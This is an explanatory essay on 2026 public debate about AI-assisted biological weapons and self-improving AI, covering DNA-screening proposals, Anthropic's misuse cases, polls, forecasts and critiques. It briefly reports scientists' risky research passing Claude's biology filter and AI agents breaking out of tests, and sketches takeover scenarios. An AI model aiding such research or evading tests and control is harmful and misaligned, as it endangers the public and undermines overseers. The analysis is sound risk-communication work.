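In 2026, people heard warnings about AI-enabled biological weapons, most of them from the companies that build the AI. There was no biological incident like the Hugging Face hack, and there is no known case of someone causing mass casualties with a biological weapon that AI helped to make.

### A letter about mail-order DNA

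On 4 June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter to US legislators, as did Meta's chief AI officer and dozens of scientists, security experts and makers of synthetic DNA. The Foundation for American Innovation's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) gives the full text.

Laboratories can order DNA online in any sequence they choose. The signatories want Congress to require sellers to check every order for dangerous sequences, confirm that the customer is legitimate, and keep records so that investigators can trace a suspicious product to its source. They want similar checks on sales of the machines that make DNA. Many of the largest sellers already screen orders voluntarily. Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill in February that would make screening compulsory,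 as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *AI CEOs from OpenAI, Anthropic, and Microsoft set aside their rivalry*.

The signatories were cautious in their claims about AI. They called the evidence on today's threat "genuinely mixed" and saw "a real possibility" that lack of knowledge will become less of a barrier to obtaining biological weapons. They also wrote that the case for screening doesn't depend on any particular view of AI. This may be why Sayash Kapoor, co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, signed alongside executives who expect AI to transform the world. For the same reason, a signature is weak evidence of how dangerous the signer thinks AI is.

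Other people described the letter with much less caution. According to the headline in Fortune, the executives had warned that AI "is making it too easy" to design and create bioweapons. The Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) wrote to the White House science office on 24 June and accurately quoted the sentence about a real possibility, but added that AI can now develop synthetic nucleic acid (DNA or the related molecule RNA), which the open letter doesn't claim. An AI model can suggest a sequence, but a company or a machine still has to make it, which is why the signatories want checks at that point.

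### Private fears and five cases

In July, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported that when its journalists privately ask AI leaders about their worst fear, almost all name a deadly pathogen that spreads too quickly and quietly to stop. Axios doesn't say how many people it asked. Two years earlier, thousands of AI researchers had said what worried them most, and Karanam's list of those worries has no separate entry for biological weapons.

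Company leaders see confidential safety tests that most researchers never see, which could explain the difference, as could the great improvement in models over those two years. The leaders also talk to one another, so their agreement may be weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions. Axios calls the scenario plausible but not likely, so the leaders may have named it mainly because it would be so deadly.

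Anthropic published the most detailed evidence on 10 September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The company described five cases in which scientists used its chatbot, Claude, in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knows, no company had published such evidence before.

| Subject of the research | How far Claude helped |
|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a virus that mosquitoes spread | A filter blocked work on a grant application, but Claude later helped to edit the project's write-ups |
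| How bird flu adapts to mammals | The filter confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help |
| The family of viruses that includes smallpox | Claude drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| Animal venoms, with the stated aim of finding new medicines | The filter let most of the work through |
| Redesigned toxins, for a national research programme | The filter let most of the work through |

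News reports focused on what Anthropic had blocked, but its filter did not stop the last three projects. Anthropic says this was by design, because the filter is meant to keep novices from learning how to make known weapons that could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic banned the accounts it found in all five cases.

Anthropic does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm or that Claude has made a biological attack imminent. It also searched 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. Jacob Klein, who leads the company's threat intelligence team, said of the chikungunya project, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised" (Volz, *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, New York Times).

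Others described the cases less carefully. *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons*, in the Washington Examiner, reported that researchers had used the models "to develop biological weapons". Andrew Weber, a former US defence official who read the report before its release, called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Anthropic had not said that these people were state-sponsored weapons developers, though Weber may be right that they were.

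The cases also involve trained scientists, whereas much of the public debate is about whether a chatbot could enable an amateur to commit bioterrorism. They are better evidence that experts want AI's help with risky research than that novices could do such research with it.

### Why there is so little to see

Volz writes that biological misuse gets less attention than cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI, partly because past examples have mostly come from research settings. An uplift trial, for instance, compares how well people do a biological task with and without an AI model. The Atlantic Council's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) cites trials in which people with modest scientific backgrounds did significantly better with AI. These trials are useful evidence, but nobody is hurt in them and there is no event for newspapers to photograph.

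The results have also changed in a way that is hard to turn into a story. A study from early 2024 found that AI did not yet give would-be bioterrorists much extra help, according to Longterm Wiki's *Could AI help bioterrorists unleash a new pandemic?*. Anthropic says its tests clearly showed that models from 2025 could not meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research, but that it can't say the same of its current models.

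Even a real case can look harmless. Klein told the New York Times that nobody announces a wish to kill everybody "in a comic book kind of way". Several countries tried to turn botulinum toxin into a weapon, and doctors now use tiny doses of it to treat migraines. The venom project in Anthropic's report could lead to painkillers or to poisons, and someone looking at the scientist's screen would have seen ordinary research.

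People have good reason to think of the benefits first. In the September CBS News poll, most Americans thought AI could lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. This makes it less strange that people in the Seismic survey expected AI to do the most good in biosecurity and pandemic prevention, since the same skills can be used to help or to harm.

When prevention works, there is no attack to report. If a DNA company turns down a suspicious order, the customer and perhaps the police know, but the public doesn't hear about it. A year without an attack could mean that the checks worked or that nobody tried to get past them.

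One safeguard did become visible in June 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that the company deliberately launched its Claude Fable 5 model with almost all biology questions blocked. AIChief's *Claude Fable dodges the powerhouse of the cell* describes how users found that it refused some basic questions that an older Claude model usually answered correctly. This probably looked like a fault to someone doing biology homework. Anthropic blocked the questions because the newer model is better at real scientific work, but users couldn't see that from a refused homework question.

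### Details that would help an attacker

A speaker could make the danger much easier to picture by explaining how an attack would work, including the laboratory steps that few people can imagine. But an attacker needs the same explanation, which makes it an information hazard, meaning true information that could help someone cause harm if published.

Publishing a technical detail about a biological weapon might help thousands of readers picture the threat slightly better, but it might also give one reader the step they were missing to make one. In computer security, researchers often report a flaw privately, wait for the maker to fix it and then publish the details, so the public eventually gets a full account. This doesn't work for most pathogens, because nobody can make the population immune to them in a few weeks.

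Withholding details makes people trust a warning less. Anthropic withheld the names of the scientists, their institutions and their countries, and many technical details. One user of the social network X complained that the company "says more stuff that cannot be verified" (Combs, 2026, *AI has been misused for biological weapons research, surveillance and cyber attacks*). The complaint is fair even if everything in the report is true. It is probably also common, since 74% of Americans told the Quinnipiac University Poll in September that they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

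Anthropic partly addressed this by showing the report to outside experts before publishing it. They included Weber and Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, who said the report gave real-world support to existing concerns. Both have worked on defence against biological threats, so a sceptic might want to hear from someone less likely to expect such threats. It is also unclear whether they saw the evidence behind the report.

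Journalists have the same problem. In April 2026 the New York Times examined transcripts of chatbots answering scientists' questions about biological weapons and described some of the answers. Readers learn more from these descriptions than from a test score, but only if editors judge correctly which details are safe to print.

Most communicators describe the outcome of an attack and leave out the method. Axios describes a scenario in which an attacker uses AI to find ways of making a known pathogen worse, and the pathogen spreads before anyone recognises it and is much harder to contain than COVID-19. The scenario is easy to follow and contains no instructions, but it covers making the pathogen, the step experts argue about most, in a single sentence about cheap, accessible tools. Leaving out the method can therefore make an attack seem easier than it is. Writers can avoid this by saying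 that a step is hard without explaining how to do it.

Historical cases are safer because the details are usually old or already public. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives readers a memorable example, the anthrax letters of 2001, but also shows how rare such attacks have been by reporting that biological agents account for only 0.02% of all terrorist attacks on record. Anthropic uses Biopreparat, a secret Soviet weapons programme that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive work. This example helps readers understand how a scientist could contribute to a weapon without knowing it. Neither case involved AI, so readers still have to imagine its role.

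Another approach is to show people an object. *How to solve AI biosecurity* (2026) describes how Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former UN weapons inspector, took a small black box into the White House in the spring of 2023. It held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could in principle have started a pandemic, and a chatbot had supplied the recipe. The officials could see how little space the ingredients took up without learning how to reproduce them. But they had to trust Casagrande about what was in the tubes, and someone with the ingredients might still be unable to put them together.

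Exercises let people experience the decisions in an attack without having to understand the science. In Dark Winter, held in June 2001, former American officials played a government facing a smallpox attack. They needed to know how many people were ill and how much vaccine was left, but not how anyone had made or released the virus. But exercises can be misunderstood. Event 201, held in New York in October 2019, simulated a coronavirus pandemic, and after COVID-19 appeared, conspiracy theorists claimed that the organisers had planned the real pandemic.

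Communicators can also talk mainly about defences, as the organisers of the June letter did. Josh Wentzel of the Foundation for American Innovation called compulsory screening "bipartisan, concrete, achievable, and noncontroversial". Wormuth, a former Secretary of the Army who signed the letter, presented it as a practical solution. A company checking an order is easy to picture, like a pharmacist checking a prescription, and describing it doesn't tell an attacker how to make anything. In the experiment on fearful and hopeful appeals, hopeful messages did most to increase support for regulation, which is some reason to expect this approach to work. But people could support screening without thinking an attack at all likely.

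Nobody seems to have tested these approaches against one another for biological misuse. Researchers could do so safely by describing an outcome to one group, a historical case to another and a defence to a third, then asking each group how likely they think an attack is and what the government should do.

### What people said about bioterrorism in 2026

Judging by its published results, the most detailed poll on biological threats in 2026 did not ask about AI. Defend Forgotten America, a group that campaigns for rural areas and small cities, surveyed 800 registered voters from 18 to 23 March. *Less Than 1 in 10 Say the US Is Fully Prepared* (Lucas, 2026) reports that 29% were extremely concerned about a biological attack. The figures were similar for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure (34%), the spread of nuclear weapons (35%) and terrorism (37%).

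The gap between biological attacks and cyberattacks is close to what chance could produce in a sample of 800 people. The United States' conflict with Iran at the time, and talk of terrorist cells inside the country, may have raised all four figures.

Only 9% of voters thought the country was extremely prepared for a biological attack, while 44% thought it somewhat prepared and about a third thought it not prepared at all. Although 86% supported more federal spending on preparedness, only 52% called it a top or high priority. The 52% is probably a better guide to how much people care about the subject, because it is easy to agree that the government should spend more on safety. Only 14% thought the national stockpile of emergency medicines was adequate, but few voters can know what is in it, and many probably answered based on their general confidence in the government.

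Two polls about AI did not measure concern about biological weapons separately. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 52% of Americans were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so by themselves. The first answer would cover biological weapons, but also hacking and propaganda. The 2025 poll published by Demand Progress named biological weapons, but in the same question as nuclear weapons and blackmail.

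These polls therefore can't show how many people fear that a chatbot will help someone start an epidemic, whether that number has changed, or whether Anthropic's report affected it. To find out, pollsters would need to start with an open question, then ask separately about that case happening within a set period, and later repeat both questions. All three polls are American, so they don't show what people in other countries think.

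### How likely experts think an attack is

Experts also disagree, mainly over what stops people from making biological weapons today. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* surveyed 111 people with experience in national security between April and July 2026. A third thought AI already meaningfully increased the risk that someone would develop a biological weapon, and another 37% expected this within two to three years. Only 12% thought it was unlikely ever to happen.

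The institute partnered with a campaign group, the Future of Life Institute, and the participants were not a random sample of the field. The participants also disagreed more in their written answers than the percentages show. Some found AI's ability to design pathogens alarming, while others insisted that production, release and planning were still the real obstacles.

An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose an attacker needs both knowledge and success in the laboratory, and the overall chance of success without AI is 1%. AI then supplies all the missing knowledge but doesn't help with the laboratory work.

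| Main obstacle | Chance of having the knowledge | Chance of then succeeding in the laboratory | Overall chance without AI | Overall chance with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 5% | 20% | 1% | 20% |
| Practical skill and materials | 80% | 1.25% | 1% | 1.25% |

The same AI makes the attack 20 times as likely to succeed in one case and 1.25 times as likely in the other. Experts who agree on what information a model can provide can therefore still disagree about whether it is dangerous.

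AI might also help with the practical work. According to the June letter, AI systems now beat virologists with doctorates on questions about laboratory procedures in the virologists' own fields. This is worrying because such questions cover know-how that people usually pick up by working in a lab. But answering questions about a procedure is easier than carrying it out, and a novice may not know what to ask when an experiment fails.

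The risk also depends on whom AI helps. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* points out that the average American mass shooter has no particular expertise or resources. Many more people could attempt an attack if AI mainly helps people like that than if it mainly helps trained biologists, though each biologist could do more damage. Tests of a model's abilities don't measure how many people would try, which is one reason it is hard to turn test results into a probability of an attack. Righetti's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025) addresses how to do this for an event with no historical precedent.

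The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine on threats from technology, has published several articles on the dispute. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) wrote that many headlines gave the impression that AI was putting sophisticated biological weapons within reach of anyone who wanted them. By June 2026 the magazine had also published *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* (Herzog, Berke and colleagues, 2026), which followed a meeting of more than 100 experts in California. The two articles are compatible, since AI can change the risk from biological weapons without putting them within everyone's reach.

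The best recent forecasts cover harm from AI in general, not just biological harm. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to estimate the chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimate was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Neither the anthrax letters nor the Tokyo subway attack reached the 50-death threshold.

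The forecasters most often expected such an event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. They ranked deliberate use of AI as a weapon lower, alongside transport accidents. This is consistent with what AI leaders told Axios, because a failed power grid can easily kill 50 people, while a pandemic is less likely but could kill millions. The median expert gave a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 if AI progress is slow, and 5% if it is rapid.

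The public is much less worried than the experts about the smaller event, although its estimates of human extinction have sometimes been higher than forecasters'. The public's lower estimate for the smaller event is a mistake only if the experts are right, and they too are predicting something that hasn't happened. Experts have read more of the evidence, but much of it consists of tests whose meaning they dispute.

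Waiting a few years will do little to show whether the experts or the public are right. The experts thought that if such an event happened by 2050, there was a one in four chance that it would come by 2031. Multiplying this by their 62% gives roughly a 16% chance of an event by 2031, and the public's 35% gives about 9% with the same timing. Someone who starts out thinking the two groups are equally likely to be right should give the experts about a 48% chance of being right if no event happens by 2031, and about 64% if one does.

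## Autumn 2026: self-improving AI enters public debate

Experts disagree about how likely a biological attack is, but they know what one would do to people. It is much less clear what anyone would see if AI began to improve itself. Even so, this danger made headlines around the world in September 2026, when a company's progress report, a resignation and an essay all came within a week.

### How an insiders' term reached the public

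The phrase "recursive self-improvement" reached specialists first. It appeared in the subtitle of Anthropic's June report, *When AI builds itself*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* brought the report to foreign-policy readers. In his August newsletter *Are we heading for an AI Hiroshima?*, Garton Ash (2026) defined the phrase as the point at which AI "itself trains each successive model of AI".

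On 6 September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company now had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI hoped to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, but admitted that it did not yet know how to get all the way to self-improvement safely. It said it wanted an informed public debate, yet it used the abbreviation "RSI" (recursive self-improvement) throughout without explaining it. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) guessed that RSI was the company's "new AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Two days after the announcement, Kahn's *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (2026) covered it in the business magazine Fortune and reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, hoped the industry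 would slow down.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic made news that week. Coxon wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that his post drew more than 125 million views.

His posts describe what future AI might be able to do, such as "hack anything", but not a sequence of events that ends in disaster. A warning can therefore spread widely without giving people a picture of the harm. In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball points out that such warnings were not new, and suggests that Coxon's may have been the final straw for people who were already uneasy. The resignation may also have helped, because readers could picture a 27-year-old giving up his job over self-improving AI even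 though they couldn't picture the AI itself.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, joined the debate. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside each AI company, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the pace of progress, and that governments then seek a global agreement. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed that pacing was needed and that Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right."

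Readers following the debate saw "self-improvement" used in both a broad and a narrow sense. Amodei wrote that it was "starting to happen", while OpenAI described "full" self-improvement as still ahead. OpenAI's November definition covers AI speeding up the development of future AI, so it already includes a chatbot that fixes one researcher's code, whereas Garton Ash's readers would have expected something much more dramatic.

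### What a 46% success rate shows

On 18 November, OpenAI published new figures in a second report with the same main title, *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI estimated that its agents, working without help, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%.

This is good evidence that AI now does useful work in AI research and that its contribution is growing, but it doesn't show that AI has become twice as good at research. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's caution that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers hand over.

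This effect could be large. In the company's breakdown by type of work, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a model's training, but only 25% of tasks that involved writing the software that runs finished models. Suppose these rates stay the same. If researchers hand over one monitoring task for every nine software tasks, the overall success rate is 30%. If they hand over equal numbers of each, it is 52%, even though the agents have not improved at either. Nobody outside the company knows how much of the actual rise came from a change in the mix of tasks.

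The 46% leaves out the work that people never hand over to AI, including most decisions about what to study, so it also isn't the share of AI research that AI does. Infobae reports that researchers on the main training stage of GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, credited people with every central idea. For the version released in November, some of them said they had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding tool. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

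The percentage also doesn't translate directly into time saved, because someone has to check the results. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person redoes every task the agent gets wrong. At a 23% success rate, the average task takes the person 2.81 hours, a saving of about 11 minutes. At 46%, it takes 2.12 hours, a saving of about 53 minutes. Doubling the success rate makes the saving more than four times as large, so the headline figure understates the change in this example. It would overstate the change if the mix of tasks had shifted towards easier ones.

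These figures don't measure how much today's models speed up the development of the next ones, which the evaluation organisation METR tried to estimate at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's estimate that AI capabilities there were advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought that AI's help with research probably explained most of the speed-up. According to thezvi, a simple extrapolation would put full self-improvement less than a year away.

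In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam draws nearly the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's data. After adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools, he estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks about 16 minutes long. He calculates that the original forecast in *AI 2027* overestimated the length of real tasks agents can complete by more than 100 times. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the recent acceleration.

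Part of this dispute comes from the choice of how often agents must succeed. The same agents can do tasks that take several hours if succeeding about half the time is enough, but only tasks that take minutes if they have to succeed four times out of five. Short tasks could still add up to much faster research if agents did thousands of them. The redactions are a bigger obstacle because Anthropic removed some of the findings that had most influenced METR's conclusions about risk, so the public could not settle the question.

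Unlike the death toll of an epidemic, a success rate doesn't measure harm, so even a perfect measurement would give people no picture of it. The rate measures how many tasks are finished, and in most jobs a higher one is good news. It would also rise if agents were doing research that makes AI safer, which is one of OpenAI's stated reasons for automating research. To find 46% frightening, a person has to imagine how finishing these tasks could lead to harm.

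### A change of pace with no scene

The clearest everyday sign of self-improvement in OpenAI's September statement is that fewer researchers were attending the sessions several teams held to help with problems in experiments. Attendance fell during 2026 as coding agents took over this work, and one team stopped holding the sessions. An empty help session is easy to picture, but it is unlikely to make people think of a catastrophe.

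Any harm from self-improving AI would come later, by a route nobody has specified. The Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times describes four disaster scenarios: a nuclear war, an engineered disease, an AI that pursues a goal without regard for people, and a takeover of the internet. Self-improvement isn't one of them. It isn't a disaster in itself, but it could make any of the four more likely or bring it about sooner. Coxon told his followers on X that he needed to work on explaining how AI would end humanity, and said specific scenarios were very difficult to convey.

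Warnings about self-improving AI may lack a specific disaster partly because of the risk itself, not only because of poor communication. Amodei worries that self-improvement could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control AI. Someone with that worry can't honestly say exactly what the AI would do, since being able to predict it would remove much of the danger. But this argument also makes the warning hard to criticize, because a speaker who is wrong would be just as unable to describe the disaster.

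Films give some people a way to picture an AI disaster. Ron Theusch, the truck driver who brought up *Terminator* in an interview about the poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, said that "people relate to that". He didn't explain how such a disaster would come about, and he said there was nothing he could do to control AI. Kelly Opp, a 62-year-old from Albuquerque who was also interviewed, came closer to describing self-improvement. She said that once the ball is rolling, AI "progresses fast on its own", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. She expected this to continue, and the speed didn't bother her. Her remark suggests that people can grasp the idea of progress that feeds itself without finding it alarming.

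The British magazine Prospect used an idea from Günther Anders, a philosopher who wrote about nuclear weapons after Hiroshima, to explain why losing control of AI is hard to picture. Anders thought that people had become able to produce things whose effects they couldn't imagine, and he called this the "Promethean gap". People can picture one dead child but not a thousand, the magazine argued. They associate nuclear war with mushroom clouds and pandemics with hospitals and morgues, but they hear about losing control of a superintelligence in terms of probabilities and model behaviour. The promised benefits of AI, such as curing a disease, are much easier to picture.

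Anders defined the gap more broadly than this. *Günther Anders' Undiscovered Critical Theory of Technology* lists several versions, including gaps between doing and feeling and between knowledge and conscience. In an essay reprinted in Aphelis' *Commandments in the Atomic Age* (2013), Anders wrote that we are "unable to conceive what we can construct", and he included the people who control the weapons, calling them "fundamentally incompetent" too. If he was right, AI researchers may lack a clear picture of the danger themselves, rather than having one and failing to pass it on. Coxon's remark fits this reading.

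In 1956 Anders wrote that "we can make hydrogen bombs" but can't sufficiently imagine the consequences (quoted in Dawsey, 2026). The comparison with self-improving AI is limited because hydrogen bombs already existed, whereas people dispute whether dangerously self-improving AI ever will. Someone who feels nothing about it may have trouble imagining the consequences, or may have considered whether it will exist and decided that it probably won't.

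Anders's remedy has the same limit. *Welcome to the Anderscene* (The Brooklyn Rail, 2024) quotes him telling readers to "have the courage to be afraid" and to force themselves to feel as much fear as the danger deserves. People can follow this advice only if they know how great the danger is. The advice could also backfire, as trying to imagine hard-to-picture symptoms did in the 1985 experiment with an invented disease.

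In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) uses an analogy to argue for stopping instead of slowing down. A car is driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and nobody in it knows where the edge is. The analogy doesn't depend on knowing what the AI will do, and it explains well why someone might want to brake without being able to see the danger. But it assumes that there is a canyon nearby, which sceptics dispute, and nothing in it corresponds to AI building AI.

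A proposed rule may be easier to picture than the danger it addresses. In November, Amodei called for legal "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). As an experiment, Anthropic promised not to use a new leading model for research on improving future models during its first 14 days. The wait resembles a quarantine, and people can understand it without knowing how a model works. Häggström thinks the delay is absurdly short. If AI reached a dangerous level after six more generations, the waiting periods would total 84 days.

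### Whether an "AI Hiroshima" would be enough

Prospect concluded that people have to recognise this catastrophe before there are survivors or ruins to learn from. Many others expect the world to wait for a disaster. Garton Ash cites a paper from the British think tank Chatham House arguing that it will take a major crisis to get countries to govern AI together. He thinks even that is too optimistic, and fears that an "AI Hiroshima" would not unite people enough.

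His reason is competition and has little to do with imagination. Companies compete for profit, and the United States and China compete for power. A government could be fully convinced of the danger and still speed up development because it expected its rival to do so. A handful of states tightly controlled the development of nuclear weapons, whereas private companies are building AI.

Garton Ash therefore points out that any precedent has a limited effect. The bombing of Hiroshima in 1945 showed clearly what an atomic bomb does to a city, yet the United States and the Soviet Union went on to build many thousands more.

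People might also draw a less clear lesson from an AI disaster than they did from the bomb. If AI agents brought down a power grid, people could blame the company that made them, the people who had failed to secure the grid, or a foreign government. Even if self-improving AI had contributed to the disaster, few would have reason to blame the speed at which AI had improved unless investigators found the connection.

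Smaller events may do more than Garton Ash expects. Coxon thinks warning shots like the Hugging Face hack have made agreements between American companies more likely, and Altman and Amodei both backed independent evaluators in the weeks after it. But the hack affected people who already understood the technology, and the agreements don't yet include China.

### What people said they feared

Pollsters were surveying people within days of these events. The table shows what four of them asked American adults that autumn. The Politico figures are from The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026), the AP-NORC results are from the Associated Press, and the rest are from the pollsters' own releases.

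| Poll | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | The risk that AI destroys humanity | 17% almost certain, 20% significant, 26% moderate |
| CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | Whether AI will harm people | Most worried about AI acting on its own, and more about people using it |
| Quinnipiac, released 30 September | Whether future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 38% very concerned, 35% somewhat concerned |
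| AP-NORC, autumn | The speed of AI development | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |

In total, 63% of Politico's respondents saw at least a moderate risk. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported that about two-thirds "warn of moderate risk", although only 26% gave that answer. The total was 61% among people who had voted for the right in 2024 and 72% among those who had voted for the left. Almost all of this gap comes from the middle of the scale, since 17% of each group thought destruction almost certain.

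Quinnipiac's 73% is higher, but people can be concerned about something they think unlikely, so the ten-point difference doesn't mean fear grew during September.

In September, 53% of respondents expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. The Quinnipiac University Poll describes this as little changed from March, before the summer's hacks and Coxon's resignation. Answers to the Reuters/Ipsos question on the future of humankind were similarly stable. News about self-improving AI may have had little effect on such answers because few people expect it to affect their daily lives.

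Answers about what to do depended heavily on the options people were given. When Politico offered a choice between a pause and unabated development, 48% chose the pause and 31% chose to continue. When Quinnipiac gave people four options, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone can evaluate its safety, while 47% preferred to slow down. In the CBS News poll, very few wanted to stop AI completely. Many people who choose a pause when it is the only cautious option would evidently be content with something milder.

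The published results from these polls don't measure whether people understand self-improvement. Quinnipiac's comparison of people who misuse AI with agents that act alone doesn't measure this, because an agent can be dangerous without having improved itself, and people could also misuse self-improving AI. The AP-NORC question comes closest because it is about pace, but the answer "too fast" could come from a teacher who can't keep up with students' use of chatbots, a worker who expects to lose a job, or someone who has read Amodei's essay.

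The other results suggest that everyday worries account for much of the concern about AI. CBS News found that people who expected AI to take jobs were also more pessimistic about other aspects of AI. In the AP-NORC poll, protecting workers was about as high a priority as keeping AI under human control. Following the news isn't a measure of understanding either, since a person can know that a company wants to slow down without knowing why.

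In a better poll, pollsters would first ask people to explain in their own words why some AI companies want to slow down. They could then ask whether companies already use AI to develop new AI, and whether this would speed up progress, slow it down or make no difference. They would ask how worried people are only after these questions. Without them, pollsters can't tell whether concern about self-improvement is low because people have rejected the idea or because they have never heard of it.

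### The charge that the industry made up the story

Ball argues that the AI industry imposed the story of AI destroying humanity, and that people have been too ready to accept it. In his view, companies drew on a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines and exploited a culture in which people find it hard to question technologists. Technologists, he says, present themselves as exceptional people whose inventions only they can understand, so calling those inventions dangerous also advertises their genius. He therefore thinks critics should challenge how the industry frames the debate instead of arguing over probabilities.

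Other critics stress where the belief came from. Zack Korman, who founded an AI security company, told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity* that he was at Oxford when the community that spread these fears took shape. He thinks many of its members now interpret every event to fit a story they have told for over a decade. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, the OpenAI adviser, makes a related point when he says doomsday arguments help companies recruit. If a company attracts people who already believe in the danger, its staff will tend to agree about it whatever the evidence is.

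These arguments give good reason to count a hundred worried employees as far fewer than a hundred independent witnesses, but they don't show that the employees are wrong. People can hold a belief for years for poor reasons and turn out to be right, and some of what these employees predicted, such as AI agents that break out of tests, has happened. Some people who warn about AI have also left the industry. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely, and told the BBC's *Newsnight* that a greater than 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade was "not unreasonable".

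Coxon anticipated the accusation that he was promoting the company and wrote that the fears were "not a marketing stunt". He told Axios that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees get their shares after six, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. This is a strong answer to the accusation, but he could be sincere and still be wrong.

Amodei's motives could be mixed, and outsiders can't separate them. He acknowledges that people accuse Anthropic of hype and of seeking rules that suit it. The company had confidentially filed draft documents for selling shares to the public, so a claim that its technology was improving at historic speed could have attracted investors. But telling the public that a product might cause a catastrophe is a risky way to sell it, and he was asking for limits that would bind his own company.

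Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* calls for proof and does not discuss motives. It objects that almost any cost seems acceptable when weighed against extinction, even though the severity of an outcome is not evidence of its likelihood. For example, a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people works out at 8,000 expected deaths, which could justify very expensive precautions against an event that will almost certainly never happen.

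The article's model of good practice is from 1942, when physicists working on the atomic bomb feared that an explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. They calculated whether the reaction could sustain itself, found that it could not, and tested the bomb three years later.

The example supports a demand for evidence, but it is less clear who should have to provide it. The physicists made sure that the atmosphere wouldn't burn before they went ahead, rather than waiting for someone to prove that it would. On the same principle, AI companies would have to show that self-improvement is safe, and OpenAI says it doesn't yet know how to make it so. AI companies also have no equations like the physicists', so the kind of proof that settled the question in 1942 may be impossible for either side.

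Some sceptics think the danger is remote. Oren Etzioni, the founding chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Broad and Metz that "we are very far away" and that he worries more about a virus escaping from a laboratory. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, said that AI causes so much concern because people don't understand it and don't feel in control of it. These two reasons are close to the two dimensions that Slovic found in the 1980s. They would explain why people fear AI whether or not the fear was justified.

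### What a warning from an interested party is worth

How much a warning should change someone's mind depends on how likely the speaker would be to give it if there were no danger. Suppose a person initially thinks there is a 10% chance that self-improving AI is a serious danger. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| Who warns | Chance they would warn if the danger is real | Chance they would warn if it isn't | Person's belief after the warning |
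|---|---|---|---|
| A company that would warn in any case | 90% | 90% | 10% |
| A company that gains something by warning | 90% | 60% | 14% |
| An employee who loses money by warning | 50% | 5% | 53% |

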